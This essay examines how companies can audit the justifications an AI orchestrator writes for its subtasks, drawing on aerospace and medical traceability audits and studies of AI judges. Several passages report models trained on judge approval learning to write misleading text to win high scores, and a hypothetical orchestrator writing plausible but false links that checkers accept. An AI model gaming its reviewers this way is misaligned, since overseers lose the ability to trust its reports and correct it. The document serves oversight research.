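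An AI's explanation can also help people judge its answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw an AI's explanation along with its answer agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and overruled 47.5% of its wrong ones. For people who saw only the answer, the figures were 62.5% and 27.5%. One likely reason is that an LSAT question includes all the information needed to check an argument about it. A manager who reads the link for a larger compute budget (d) has no comparable information to check it against.

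### What to show the checker, and when

Hiding the links would protect a weak checker. The links would also no longer affect approval, so the orchestrator would gain nothing by polishing them, and they could still serve as a record. But a strong checker would lose useful evidence. For example, it couldn't tell from the instruction alone, to route tickets by topic (a), that transfers take up 5 of the 20 hours.

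A compromise is to have the checker give one verdict after seeing only the subtask and the objective, and a second after reading the link. If the link turns a rejection into an acceptance, software could pass the case to a person or a stronger model. This would have flagged every case in which Llama's first verdict was right and the reasoning then misled it. Howe and Carroll worry that, in systems where small checkers pass doubtful cases upwards, a small checker convinced by bad reasoning won't refer the case. The change of verdict would trigger the referral even then.

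The second verdict should probably come from a fresh copy of the checker that hasn't been shown the first verdict. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that showing a model a wrong earlier label in an industry classification task blocked 48% of error corrections. The second copy should also be able to consult the plan and the files. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026) found that two judges' agreement with reference preferences was 4.3 and 5.6 percentage points lower when they had to decide from a frozen record of evidence than when they listed evidence and decided in one step.

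The wording of the question also affects what a checker catches. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations of why a rule system had denied a request. In one example, a family applying for public housing is told that its assets are over the limit. This is true, but the family also owns a suitable home, which separately disqualifies it, so reducing its assets wouldn't help. When AI judges were asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they passed nearly every explanation, including those that wouldn't help the applicant qualify. A strong judge could identify the unhelpful explanations when asked whether acting on them would work. For (d), the checker should therefore ask whether a larger compute budget would shorten replies at this company, rather than whether computing capacity speeds up drafting.

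Using a checker stronger than the orchestrator would help with most of these problems, but it is expensive, and a company may already be using the strongest model it can afford as its orchestrator. A stronger checker also offers less protection once a model has been trained on a judge's approval. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, rewarded small models for high scores from various AI judges. When the judge scored answers without reasoning first, the models ended up with top marks from that judge and poor marks from a stronger one. Using a larger judge of this kind only delayed the problem. When the judge reasoned first, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to get high scores from much stronger judges as well, including one not used in its training, by writing misleading text rather than better answers. A company that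 trains its orchestrator on approved links would therefore need to measure the value of some subtasks directly, to find out whether a rising approval rate means better plans.

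## How engineering audits test whether a link is real

Measuring the value of every subtask would cost too much, so a company also needs a way to inspect the links. Engineers who build spacecraft and aircraft audit the links between their requirements. They start with checks that software can do without understanding the project and finish with checks that take expert knowledge and many hours of reading. Most of the problems in the support-desk plan show up only in the expert checks.

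### Checking the shape of the record

At the start of an audit, the record shows only items and the links between them. At NASA, these links run from higher-level requirements to software requirements, then to design, then to code. Others connect the software requirements to tests, known defects and hazards. NASA requires all six kinds of link for its more critical classes of software, A to C, but only three for class D.

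The auditor looks for breaks in the pattern.

| Fault | Meaning | Support-desk example |
|---|---|---|
| Childless parent | No item serves this objective | No subtask links to customer satisfaction |
| Orphan | The item has no parent | A subtask to redesign the company's logo, with no objective recorded |
| Partial trace | The item has some of its links but not all | Routing by topic (a) links to the objective, but nobody has planned a test of it |
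| Circular trace | The item leads back to itself | The orchestrator justifies more computing capacity (d) by a planned analysis, and the analysis by the spare capacity |

Software can find all four by counting the arrows at each box, then following the arrows upward from each box until it reaches the top-level objective or returns to where it started.

The first row describes a real gap in the plan. The managers asked for faster replies without lower customer satisfaction, but all four links are about speed. If the record lists satisfaction as a separate aim, that aim has no children, so an auditor would ask which part of the plan protects it and quickly find the closing of silent tickets (b). If the record holds the whole objective as one entry, the audit can't detect the gap.

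Otherwise the plan passes. All four subtasks have a parent, so the orphan check accepts the bad ones along with the good one. *Advanced Traceability*, a chapter of Hull, Jackson and Dick's textbook *Requirements Engineering* (2005), describes a defence contractor preparing for a customer's traceability audit. Staff had spread the requirements along one side of the office floor and the code along the other, and taped string between them. An auditor could have followed every string from a requirement to the code without learning why the two were connected.

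The record can also go out of date during an audit. On one NASA project, independent reviewers received only lists of changes, so they analysed requirements that the developers had already deleted. Some parent requirements were missing while their child requirements remained. NASA advises giving reviewers a complete snapshot of the requirements every month. An orchestrator may revise its plan every few minutes, so its auditors would also need a complete snapshot of the plan.

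### Parents that can absorb anything

The easiest way to eliminate an orphan, a requirement with no parent, is to assign it one. NASA's SWE-052 lets projects trace a requirement that arose during design to a general parent such as "system implementation".

Every interface, tool and line of code helps implement the system, so anything can be placed under a parent requirement that says "implement the system." Once that requirement exists, an engineer can file any unwanted feature under it, and the orphan count drops to zero without anyone deciding whether the project needs the feature.

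Besides the separate justification for derived requirements, NASA wants the team to confirm that anything new falls within the project's scope and isn't "gold plating", or unnecessary functionality. Both safeguards depend on someone reading the item and judging it, and the link to the general parent doesn't help them do that.

SWE-052 also offers a better option, tracing the requirement to the design decision that produced it. Suppose the orchestrator decides to try out routing on a copy of last month's tickets and needs a test account on the ticket system to do it. If the trial is later cancelled, a link to that decision shows that the account is no longer needed and can be closed, whereas an account linked to "support operations" could stay open for years.

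In software such as Paperclip, where tasks can inherit a goal from their project, it is easy to create a catch-all parent by accident, for example by setting up a project called "General improvements". A quick way to find such parents is to count the subtasks under each one. If 60 of 200 subtasks sit under "support operations", an auditor can start by reading those 60.

### Declaring that an item has no parent

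Aviation has a more honest way to record items that nobody asked for, set out in DO-178C, the standard that most makers of aircraft software follow to get their products approved. For example, the processor that developers have chosen may need code to handle interrupts, the signals that make it pause one job to deal with another, even though no requirement for the aircraft mentions them. The developers declare the code's requirement as derived, explain why it exists and send it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

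*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. The reconstruction includes the duty to send derived requirements to the safety assessors even for Level D software, the least critical level for which the standard sets any objectives. This is presumably because safety assessors work from what they know the system will do, so a function the software team adds without telling them could create a hazard they never considered.

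Letting engineers label a requirement "derived" takes away much of the incentive to invent a link. They don't need to pretend that interrupt handling came from the aircraft's requirements. A rule that every subtask must link to the top-level objective doesn't allow this option. An orchestrator with a useful but indirect subtask has to write something in the field, so the rule itself produces some invented links.

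A "derived" option would suit the request for computing capacity (d). The orchestrator could write that no objective requires more capacity, that the capacity is for running three sub-agents at once, and that the request should go to whoever controls the budget. But if derived subtasks are reviewed carefully and linked ones only briefly, an orchestrator trained on approvals will learn to write links instead. The company could reduce that incentive by reviewing a random share of the linked subtasks just as carefully.

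### Comparing a child with its parent

Under DO-178C, showing that a link exists is separate from showing that it is true. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, developers must show both that the software's high-level requirements are traceable to the system requirements and that they comply with those system requirements. Closing silent tickets can be traced to the managers' objective but doesn't comply with it.

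To judge compliance, somebody has to think about what the parent requirement is for. According to NASA's *8.54*, a handbook page on analysing requirements, a requirement is correct if it is appropriate for meeting the objectives of the requirements above it. NASA suggests comparing the requirements with scenarios of the system in use, and recommends walking through these scenarios with operations staff and users as well as developers, testers and safety engineers.

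One scenario refutes (b). A customer writes at 6 p.m. on Friday, after the support team has left for the weekend. The script closes the ticket at 6 p.m. on Saturday, before anyone has read it. The team's working hours matter here but appear in neither the subtask nor the link, though a member of the support team would supply them immediately.

Some of NASA's software teams write the reason into the requirement itself, using the form "As a [role], I want [requirement], so that [goal]". The last clause effectively links the requirement to its goal. Under the heading "Audit rationale", SWE-052 also instructs assurance staff to confirm that links include "clear justifications" for the decisions behind them. This is about as close as engineering practice comes to reviewing an orchestrator's sentences. However, the instruction gives no method for telling whether a clear justification, such as any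 of the four sentences in the support-desk table, is true.

### Arguing that the children are enough

A parent requirement may fail even when each of its children is sensible, because the children together may not be enough to meet it. Hull, Jackson and Dick give the example of a military vehicle that a driver must be able to use on "terrain type 4A". The record for this requirement lists three children: the vehicle must send power to all its wheels, have at least 25 cm of ground clearance and weigh no more than 1.5 tonnes. A non-expert can't tell whether these are enough, or why the weight limit is 1.5 tonnes rather than 2.

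Their remedy is a satisfaction argument, which sits between the parent and its children and explains how the children meet the parent. It is a prose relative of the formal proofs described earlier. For the vehicle, the argument explains that type 4A is soft, wet mud, which limits weight. A fuller version adds a fourth child, that the vehicle have three axles, and a fact about the world, that the ground can support half a tonne per axle. The limit now follows:

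3 axles × 0.5 tonnes = 1.5 tonnes.

Anyone can check this, and anyone can see that a two-axle version could weigh only 1 tonne.

The argument also records how the child requirements combine. The requirement that a cooker boil 10 litres of water in 4 minutes has three children, which call for an electric plate, a gas ring and a gas supply at a certain pressure. The cooker needs either the plate or both the ring and the gas supply, but a plain table of links seems to show that it needs all three. An auditor who knows how the children combine won't report a gap when the designers leave out the plate.

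Writing down the facts a design relies on matters because those facts can change. According to *Advanced Traceability*, the New York subway had a series of accidents in the 1970s because its signalling relied on an old assumption about stopping distances. Trains had since grown heavier and took longer to stop, so the unchanged software no longer met its requirements. Hull, Jackson and Dick therefore want engineers to review the satisfaction argument whenever they review a requirement. They also suggest starting the argument with "This requirement will be satisfied by", which makes it harder to drift into general praise of the design.

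Standards don't always meet this test. Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C rarely explains why meeting its objectives is enough to support its conclusions. Where they found no reason, they wrote only that the objectives were sufficient.

### A satisfaction argument for the support desk

Suppose the managers have already thrown out the database copy (c) and the compute budget (d), and ask the orchestrator for a satisfaction argument covering the other two subtasks. It writes:

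*This objective will be satisfied by routing tickets by topic, which saves 4 hours, and by closing tickets that have been silent for a day, which saves 8 hours. The plan needs both.*

The arithmetic is right, since 20 − 4 − 8 = 8. The argument rests on four assumptions, which the orchestrator also has to list:

1. Transfers between teams take up 5 of the 20 hours, and routing prevents most of them.
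2. A ticket that has been silent for a day needs no further reply.
3. Closing such tickets frees enough staff time to answer the rest 8 hours sooner on average.
4. Neither change lowers customer satisfaction.

The managers can check the first assumption against their records. The second is false, because some tickets are inactive only because the company hasn't answered them.

Assumptions 2 and 3 also undermine each other, which an auditor could notice without any records. If silent tickets need no reply, staff spend hardly any time on them, and closing them frees hardly any. If they do need replies, closing them frees plenty of time but leaves those customers without an answer, which puts assumption 4 in doubt. The wording of the original link hid this conflict. "Inactive" suggests that the work on the tickets is finished, but closing them would let staff "reach the customers who still need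 help sooner" only if the tickets were taking up staff time.

Without (b), the plan gets to 16 hours, and the orchestrator must find another 8. It could keep a narrower version of (b) that closes a ticket only if the company wrote last and the customer has stopped replying. Assumption 2 would then be roughly true, but this version would save almost nothing. Moving staff to the night shift might work better.

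A satisfaction argument tests whether a link is substantive but doesn't test whether it is faithful. The orchestrator may have made up some of the numbers, but an invented figure for transfers is much easier to catch than a vague claim about them.

### Checking a requirement piece by piece

A satisfaction argument can still skip part of the parent requirement. In *Toward Automating Requirements Satisfaction Assessment*, Holbrook, Hayes and Dekhtyar guard against this by splitting each requirement into short phrases and checking whether the design addresses each one. Under one requirement for a NASA science instrument, the software must count repeated errors and, once the count passes 250 in a reporting period, replace the error code with a sequence containing the original code and the number of occurrences. Someone checking phrase by phrase would probably notice if a design counted the errors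 but never reported the total, which a hurried reader might miss.

This work is slow. Two analysts spent 160 hours matching phrases for that instrument, which had 235 requirements and 220 design elements. That comes to about 41 minutes per requirement. For a small open-source planning program with 17 requirements, they needed 19 hours, or about 67 minutes per requirement.

Holbrook and colleagues tried to automate the matching with a method that compares the words in two phrases and gives more weight to rare ones. At its best setting for the instrument, the method found 74% of the 959 true matches, but only about a quarter of its suggestions were right. An analyst would have to sort through roughly 2,900 suggestions to find 710 good ones, and would still miss about 250. On the smaller program, the method found 66% of the matches, and nearly half of its suggestions were right. The researchers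 always intended a person to check the results.

Word matching can also fail because, as noted earlier, an orchestrator can repeat the objective's words in every subtask. A reader, or a model that judges meaning, has to decide whether each subtask addresses the objective.

Holbrook and colleagues work from the parent to the child. An auditor could also start from the child, splitting up the subtask and asking what each piece is for. In (c), the pieces would be "copy", "the whole customer database" and "to an outside analytics service". The objective gives no reason to copy the whole database or to send it outside the company. The orphan check misses this kind of excess because it checks only whether each whole item has a parent, and (c) does.

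### Testing the claim

The last part of the audit covers tests, and NASA wants its table to show at least one for every software requirement. An empty cell means that nobody has planned to test that requirement, and a test linked to no requirement is probably unnecessary, but here too a full table shows only that tests exist.

A test of the child can be mistaken for a test of the link. A programmer could confirm that the script for (b) closes every ticket after exactly 24 hours of silence without checking whether doing so serves the parent task. Holloway and Graydon make the same point about aircraft software, which can satisfy its high-level requirements perfectly and still fail to do its job if those requirements poorly reflect what the system needs. DO-178C therefore requires evidence both that the requirements are right and that the code meets them.

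A test of the link would measure what happens to customers. The script for (b) would pass if the test measured only the average over answered tickets, so the managers also need to measure the share of customers who get a reply. They should choose both measures before the orchestrator starts work, because an orchestrator that chose its own test might use only the average.

### Who does the checking

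The people who write links are badly placed to audit them. DO-178C addresses this by requiring some checks to be independent, meaning that someone other than the item's developer does them. The more harm a software failure could do, the more checks must be independent. According to Holloway and Graydon, the independent checks at Level B, the second most critical level, include whether the requirements comply with those above them, whether they are accurate and consistent, and whether the code complies with the requirements below system level. Traceability checks do not become independent at this level. The standard apparently requires a second person for checks that need judgment, and lets the team that made the links check that they exist.

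The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, provides outside review. Its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011) set out four reviews spread over the life of a project.

| Review | Usual timing | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | When most plans and standards are complete | Would following these plans satisfy the standard? |
| Development | When at least half of the requirements, design and code are complete | Have the developers followed their plans, with traces from system requirements down to code? |
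| Verification | When at least half of the testing data is complete | Do the tests cover the requirements and the code? |
| Final | After the final build | Does the finished product comply, and are the open problems settled? |

The planning review took place before most of the software existed, when a bad plan was still easy to change. Review teams needed at least one person who understood software engineering, configuration management and quality assurance, and one who knew the system's requirements and safety assessment. For each objective a developer failed to meet, the reviewers recorded what the developer had done and why it fell short, in enough detail for someone to reconstruct the finding later. A checker that returns only "accepted" or "rejected" provides no such record.

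In 2017, the FAA deleted part of the order's chapter on reviews "to allow flexibility", and the current version, *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), no longer divides reviews into numbered stages. The number of reviews, "if any", depends on factors such as how critical and novel the software is and how experienced the developer is.

Reviewers mostly work by sampling, for instance by following a system requirement through the design and the code to its test results. A company could audit an orchestrator the same way, by tracing a few subtasks to measured results instead of skimming a thousand sentences of justification. If 10% of the subtasks are bad, a random sample of 20 will include at least one bad subtask about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). That would show that the plan has a problem, though most of the bad subtasks would remain undiscovered.

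The FAA delegates some of the reviews to authorised designees, who, it noted in 2011, work directly with or for the software's developer. Designees usually know the project well, which helps them check meaning, but they may also have reasons to want it approved. One stated purpose of the FAA's reviews is to monitor the designees.

An AI checker raises a similar difficulty. A fresh copy of the orchestrator's model is formally a separate reviewer because it didn't write the link, but it has had the same training. If the orchestrator assumed that a silent ticket is a finished one, the copy may well assume it too. The support team would be better at reviewing that assumption because its members know which silent tickets are still waiting for them.

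## What the record of traceability audits shows

Engineers in regulated industries have kept tables of traceability links for decades. Researchers found serious gaps in most of the tables they examined. They also studied the people who review such tables, and found that reviewers tended to make the best ones worse.

### What regulators receive

Medical device makers must convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that their software is safe, partly by submitting links from hazards and requirements to design and tests. For *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (2013), Mader, Jones and colleagues examined the links in ten submissions and found nine widespread problems that made it harder for regulators to evaluate the products' safety promptly.

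*Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2015), the report of a week-long seminar, says that every submission made some attempt to follow the FDA's guidance, but almost all had serious faults. Some lacked links or whole chains of links, some had redundant links, and some had links at an unhelpful level of detail, such as a requirement for a single alarm that pointed to an entire design document. As a result, the reader often couldn't tell why a particular link was there.

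Ten submissions are too few to show how common each fault is across the industry. But these manufacturers knew a regulator would read their tables, so tables that nobody outside the company reads are probably no better.

Patrick Rempel and colleagues (2014) compared seven projects from the car, aviation, medical and space industries with the guidelines that apply to them. Their method identifies which kinds of document a guideline requires to be linked to which, then searches the project's records for gaps. According to Cleland-Huang and colleagues, the problems this revealed were similar to those in the FDA submissions.

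This method finds missing links. It reports a gap when a requirement has no test, but not when the requirement is linked to a test of something else. A count of missing links therefore doesn't measure how many of the existing links are true, and a project with no gaps could still have a table full of false links.

### Links written for the certifier

Many tables are poor because nobody needed them until the end of the project. Jane Cleland-Huang told the seminar that engineers she had talked to said teams often add links as an afterthought, mainly to comply with the rules. She partly blamed the rules, which demand links between almost every pair of document types and give only weak reasons for each. Companies deliver some of the links, certifiers tend to accept them, and the next company learns that a partial table is enough.

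Legesse, in *AI-Enhanced Requirements Traceability Using MBSE and Large Language Models for Complex Systems*, describes the same habit from inside NASA. Under schedule pressure, engineers put technical progress first and often complete the tables close to the acceptance review, when the gaps are found. Projects also inherit requirements from earlier missions and don't always delete the ones that no longer apply.

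Certifiers want links because a good table suggests that the team followed a careful process, and because individual links show that the design deals with particular hazards. A link added in the week before certification is worthless as evidence of process, because it can't show that the requirement guided the work. It may still be useful as evidence about the design, since the alarm code may deal with the hazard. In the terms used for orchestrators, such a link can be substantive even though it is no evidence of how anyone made the choice.

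Filling gaps late also weakens the second kind of evidence, because a person with a gap to fill looks for a parent instead of asking whether the item should exist. Suppose that, during normal work, engineers link 90% of the code a product needs and 10% of the code it doesn't. A link then has a discrimination of 9. Before certification, the team goes through everything without a link and finds a parent for nine items in ten, needed or not. Now 99% of the needed code has a link, but so does 91% of the unneeded code:

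D = 99 / 91 ≈ 1.09.

The table is far more complete than before and tells the certifier almost nothing about which code the product needs.

Shiva Nejati, another speaker at the seminar, had watched certifiers inspect safety software and found that links between safety requirements and design often lacked necessary detail. Suppliers had to fill the gaps afterwards, at high cost and sometimes with unsatisfactory results. In *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), the record of a later workshop, Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues say one advantage of adding links afterwards is that a project can assign one or two people to the job instead of leaving it to whoever is free. Those people might also be more sceptical than the developers, although the workshop didn't test this.

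Links written on time still go out of date, because developers keep changing the code without updating them. Mona Rahimi described to the 2015 seminar how a table of links gradually becomes so tangled that nobody trusts it. One remedy is to record links as part of the work, for instance by requiring developers to tag each code change with the request that prompted it. The workshop participants noted that this is useful immediately, since the tagged change closes the request, whereas a link made for certification may not be useful until the project reaches a milestone.

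Good links help the people who use them. Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed had 71 people repeat real programming tasks on two existing projects, half of the tasks with links from requirements to code and half without. With links, people worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. A programmer who follows a false link will probably notice that the code is irrelevant, but a certifier who only reads the table can't catch the error this way because they never look at the code.

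### When people correct a table of links

In *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing*, Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues tested how well 84 students on software engineering courses could check traceability links. Each student received a table of suggested links between 32 requirements and 17 tests for a small program that formats Java code, and had about an hour to remove false links and add missing ones. The researchers had agreed on 23 true links.

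The researchers had built some starting tables to be accurate and others to be poor, as measured by precision (the share of a table's links that are true) and recall (the share of all true links that the table contains). The results below divide these tables at 50% on each measure. Each cell gives the average after correction, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

| Starting table | Students | Precision | Recall |
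|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision, low recall | 10 | 64% (+38) | 65% (+34) |
| Low precision, high recall | 26 | 53% (+21) | 61% (−11) |
| High precision, low recall | 14 | 61% (−15) | 53% (+24) |
| High precision, high recall | 34 | 73% (−2) | 64% (−7) |

The students greatly improved the worst tables and made the best ones slightly worse. Cuddeback (2010), in *Automated Requirements Traceability*, had seen the same pattern in the first 33 of these students, whose corrected tables moved towards a similar accuracy regardless of how accurate they were initially.

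This is partly because a nearly perfect table can get much worse but only slightly better. But it also suggests that the accuracy of the corrected tables reflected the students' own accuracy rather than that of the original tables. If so, a manager who receives a corrected table learns more about the reviewer's accuracy than about that of whoever wrote the links.

None of the 84 students produced the true table, though at least one student found each true link. Experience with software engineering or tracing made no significant difference, and neither did confidence. The starting table did matter, and so did the effort students reported putting into checking the suggested links. The 14 who reported checking nearly every link threw out many true ones and lost 24 points of recall on average, while the 62 who reported less checking gained 5.

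Thirteen of the students used software that logged their actions, and Kong (2012), in *Improving Traceability Recovery Techniques Through the Study of Tracing Methods*, gives each one's results. One student started with 20 true links and 8 false ones and submitted 14 true and 1 false. If this student only removed links, the discrimination was

D = (14 / 20) / (1 / 8) = 5.6,

which is better than the "stricter check" in the earlier calculations. It still cost 6 of the 20 true links. Another student started with 16 true links and 2 false ones and submitted 12 true and 21 false.

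The participants were students working on one small program, and they received the same extra credit however well they did. A professional with months on a project would know it much better. Even so, the results are a problem for any company that treats a reviewer's approval as final. In an orchestrator's plan, losing a true link could mean losing a useful subtask.

### Slow decisions and changed minds

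*Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?* (Chitre, Hayes and Dekhtyar, 2018) summarises two patterns in the logs. People tended to decide wrongly when they took unusually long for them over a link, and when they went back and reversed a decision. There were too few cases for either pattern to be statistically significant.

Chitre and colleagues wonder whether people judge links best by quick intuition. A simpler explanation is that hard links take longer to judge and produce more errors, in which case hurrying the reviewer wouldn't help.

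Researchers tested a version of the software that warned users who were slow or about to reverse a decision. The nine people who received warnings found 96% of the true links, compared with 78% for the five who didn't. Their precision was also higher, at 16% against 8%, but most of the links in both groups' tables were false. The groups were very small. They had started out equal in size, but more people in the unwarned group failed to finish, so the comparison may not be fair.

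In *Departures from Optimality*, Niu, Mahmoud and colleagues took a model that biologists use for foraging animals and compared it with how six people traced requirements to code. According to the model, a bird should leave a patch of berries once it could expect a better yield elsewhere. The six people examined too many unpromising candidates and stayed with them too long.

When someone at a company pauses for a long time while checking an orchestrator's link, the pause is probably most useful as a sign that the text doesn't contain the answer. A manager could reread the link for a larger compute budget (d) for an hour without learning whether computing capacity delays replies, and would find out faster by asking the support team.

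### Software that suggests links

Legesse's trial at NASA, from 2025, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for parents for requirements that had none or had the wrong one. The system works in stages:

1. The model reads each requirement in its original document and writes a description of what it means.
2. It picks the documents most likely to contain the parent.
3. It proposes up to five parents from each of those documents.
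4. It rates its confidence in each proposal, and only those with a high rating go to an engineer.

Software also checks that each proposed document or parent exists. If the model names one that doesn't, it tries again, and if that fails too, the system reports that it can't recommend a parent.

The system suggested 178 parent requirements, and the work took hours instead of weeks. Experienced engineers rated 55% of the suggestions as strong or moderate matches, and another 15% named the right document but the wrong requirement. The remaining 30%, about 53 suggestions, were wrong altogether, even though the model had presumably rated its confidence in them as high.

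Legesse chose difficult material, with requirements that were badly written or left over from other missions, and reports much better results in early tests on well-written ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better. But a leftover requirement may have no true parent. Ideally, the system would then leave it unlinked so that someone deletes it, but the figures don't show how often it did so. A system that is good at finding plausible parents could hide the items that auditors most need to find.

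The model gave a reason for each suggestion, but Legesse doesn't use the reasons to decide whether a link is right, arguing that "LLMs don't rationalize what they do well". Legesse uses them only to find patterns in the bad suggestions, so that the engineers can write better examples for the model's instructions. This works even if the reasons are unfaithful.

In *AEGIS*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) present a newer method for finding links between requirements and code. It starts with a list of files whose text resembles the requirement, then revises the list using connections between files, such as one calling another. They tested it on 13 Java projects with 1,691 requirements and 8,245 known links. It had the best average on nine of ten measures when compared with 43 versions of other methods.

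When AEGIS chose how many files to suggest, about six per requirement on average, it was still wrong more often than right, with 29% precision and 38% recall. These figures slightly understate its performance because 129 requirements have no known links and count as zero. AEGIS also uses a small language model to compare texts, so these results don't show what the strongest current models could do.

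One of the projects requires a service that supplies the time, and one of the files that implement it is a general-purpose "factory", which creates components for other code on request. Two text-based methods ranked this file 610th and 381st. AEGIS ranked it seventh because of its connections to the time service. The evidence for the link was in what the file does, with hardly any in its wording. An orchestrator's links have the opposite problem, because their wording always suggests a connection that the subtask may not have.

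### From engineers to orchestrators

No comparable field study of links written by orchestrators appears to exist, so the engineering record is the nearest substitute. In that record, people who must supply links they don't use themselves supply them late and do just enough to pass review. Much the same incentive probably applies to an orchestrator that has to fill in a "reason" field for every subtask, except that the review comes many times a day instead of once at the end of a project.

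Missing links may not be a problem with AI orchestrators. An engineer who is short of time leaves a cell empty, but software can reject a subtask until the orchestrator fills in the field. An orchestrator's table could therefore satisfy, from the first day, every rule that Rempel and colleagues applied. Its only faults would then be false or useless links, which those rules can't detect.

Those faults would also be harder for a reader to notice. The FDA's reviewers could see that the tables were weak. An engineer who doesn't know why a piece of code exists tends to write something vague, or nothing, so the reader can tell that something is missing. An orchestrator writes an equally confident sentence whether or not it knows anything about the support desk. If a company switched from links written by staff to links written by AI, its auditors might record fewer problems even if the work hadn't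 improved.

Human reviewers' behavior is harder to predict. In Dekhtyar and colleagues' study, students compared requirements with tests without seeing any argument for linking them, and the most diligent students rejected too many true links. People reviewing an orchestrator's links would also see a persuasive reason for each one. Since AI judges shown a plain justification accepted more answers, both correct and incorrect, human reviewers might well accept too many links.

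They would also face a different sort of question. Someone who understands the program can usually tell whether a test covers a requirement by reading both. But even an expert may not know whether routing tickets by topic (a) will shorten replies until the company has tried it, because the answer depends on how the company works.

The number of subtasks also makes careful auditing difficult. The analysts who matched requirements for a NASA instrument phrase by phrase needed about 41 minutes for each one. At that rate, one person working full-time would need 683 hours, or 17 weeks, to check 1,000 subtasks. At one minute each, the same person could finish in a little over two days, but wouldn't have time to look anything up, and an orchestrator could produce another 1,000 subtasks in the meantime.

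Recording links during the work is a burden for engineers, but an orchestrator can do it quickly and with little effort, and software can timestamp each link. An auditor could then see which links the orchestrator added after the work was finished, which is often impossible with a table that engineers completed just before certification. However, the timestamp wouldn't show whether the orchestrator had already chosen the subtask when it wrote the link.

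The most serious difference is that many subtasks end before anyone reviews them. A medical device stays off the market while the FDA reads the submission, so the manufacturer can still correct a fault the links reveal. An AI can copy a customer database in minutes, and a reviewer who objects the next morning can't be sure of getting the data back.

A link written after a subtask has ended can also cite the result. Once the script for closing silent tickets (b) has run for a few weeks, the orchestrator could write that closing inactive tickets cut the average reply time from 20 hours to 8. This link would look better supported than the original because both figures would match the company's records, but a quarter of the customers would still be waiting for an answer.

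## Tests that an empty justification would fail

An orchestrator could report that closing inactive tickets cut the average reply time from 20 hours to 8, whether or not every customer had received an answer. A manager might approve on the basis of that sentence, but couldn't tell from it whether every customer had been answered.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) bases a method for checking AI agents on the difference between two uses of language. Lumbroso calls language "cybernetic" when it gets something done, as in "pass the salt", and "epistemic" when it helps someone understand, as in an explanation of why a proof works. Both uses are legitimate, but text written as an explanation is a problem when it serves only to win approval.

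Suppose a coding agent reports that it settled a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. That could be a true account or a way to avoid questions. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to a service the team had removed, a reader can open the file and check. The added reason would also have been different if the older version had been the right one to keep. An agent can still invent such a reason, but a reader who checks it can catch the invention. Being able to check seems to matter in practice. Kim and colleagues (2025), whom Lumbroso cites, found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources they could check or inconsistencies they could notice helped them tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

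Lumbroso therefore wants every important choice to come with a condition, which someone else can test, under which it would have gone the other way. For routing tickets by topic (a), the condition might be that transfers take less than an hour of the average reply time. None of the four links in the support-desk table includes such a condition.

Ordinary logs don't provide such a test. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) separates evidence that an organisation followed a process from evidence that lets someone reconstruct and judge a decision. For example, a log may record that a person overrode an automated decision without showing whether that person exercised any judgment.

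### Predicting what the agent will do

In Lumbroso's test, a reader who took no part in the work sees only the record of a choice and predicts whether a particular change to the task would lead to a different choice. Someone then runs the same model twice from scratch, once on the original brief and once on the changed one, without showing it the record. The table lists the possible results.

| | The choice changes | The choice stays the same |
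|---|---|---|
| Record predicts a change | The stated condition appears to matter | The condition may be decoration |
| Record predicts no change | Something unstated may have influenced the choice | Nothing contradicts the record |

A mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the justification was empty, because the model may behave erratically or have lacked some context in the new runs.

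To test the link for (a), someone could change the company's records so that transfers take 20 minutes instead of 5 hours. If the recorded justification is faithful, (a) should drop out of the plan. As a control, the tester could change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the company's website, which should leave (a) in place. If (a) stays in the plan after both changes, the 5 hours probably played no part in the choice. The test measures only faithfulness, so it can show that the choice depends on the figure but not that the figure is right.

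Lumbroso hasn't yet run the test on any case. Other researchers have run similar tests on simpler choices, to see whether an explanation helps someone predict a model's answer to a slightly different question.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make judgments with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Five other models then predicted what each model would answer in a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured

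gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver. If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, the gain is 8/30, or about 27%. Across the 18 models, it ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations evidently contained real information about how the models chose, though they left most of the prediction errors in place.

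Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, left all five predictors with the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

People seem to gain less from explanations than models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Seeing the model's explanation of an earlier answer raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which may be due to chance. Weak AI judges improved by about 30 percentage points and strong ones by about 15. People did best when the explanation stated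 a rule that applied directly to the new question. A persuasive detail sometimes led them to abandon a correct guess.

A manager who reads an orchestrator's links may likewise become much more confident about its behaviour without predicting it much better. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes an earlier experiment that showed no correlation between how convincing people found explanations and how well the explanations helped them predict.

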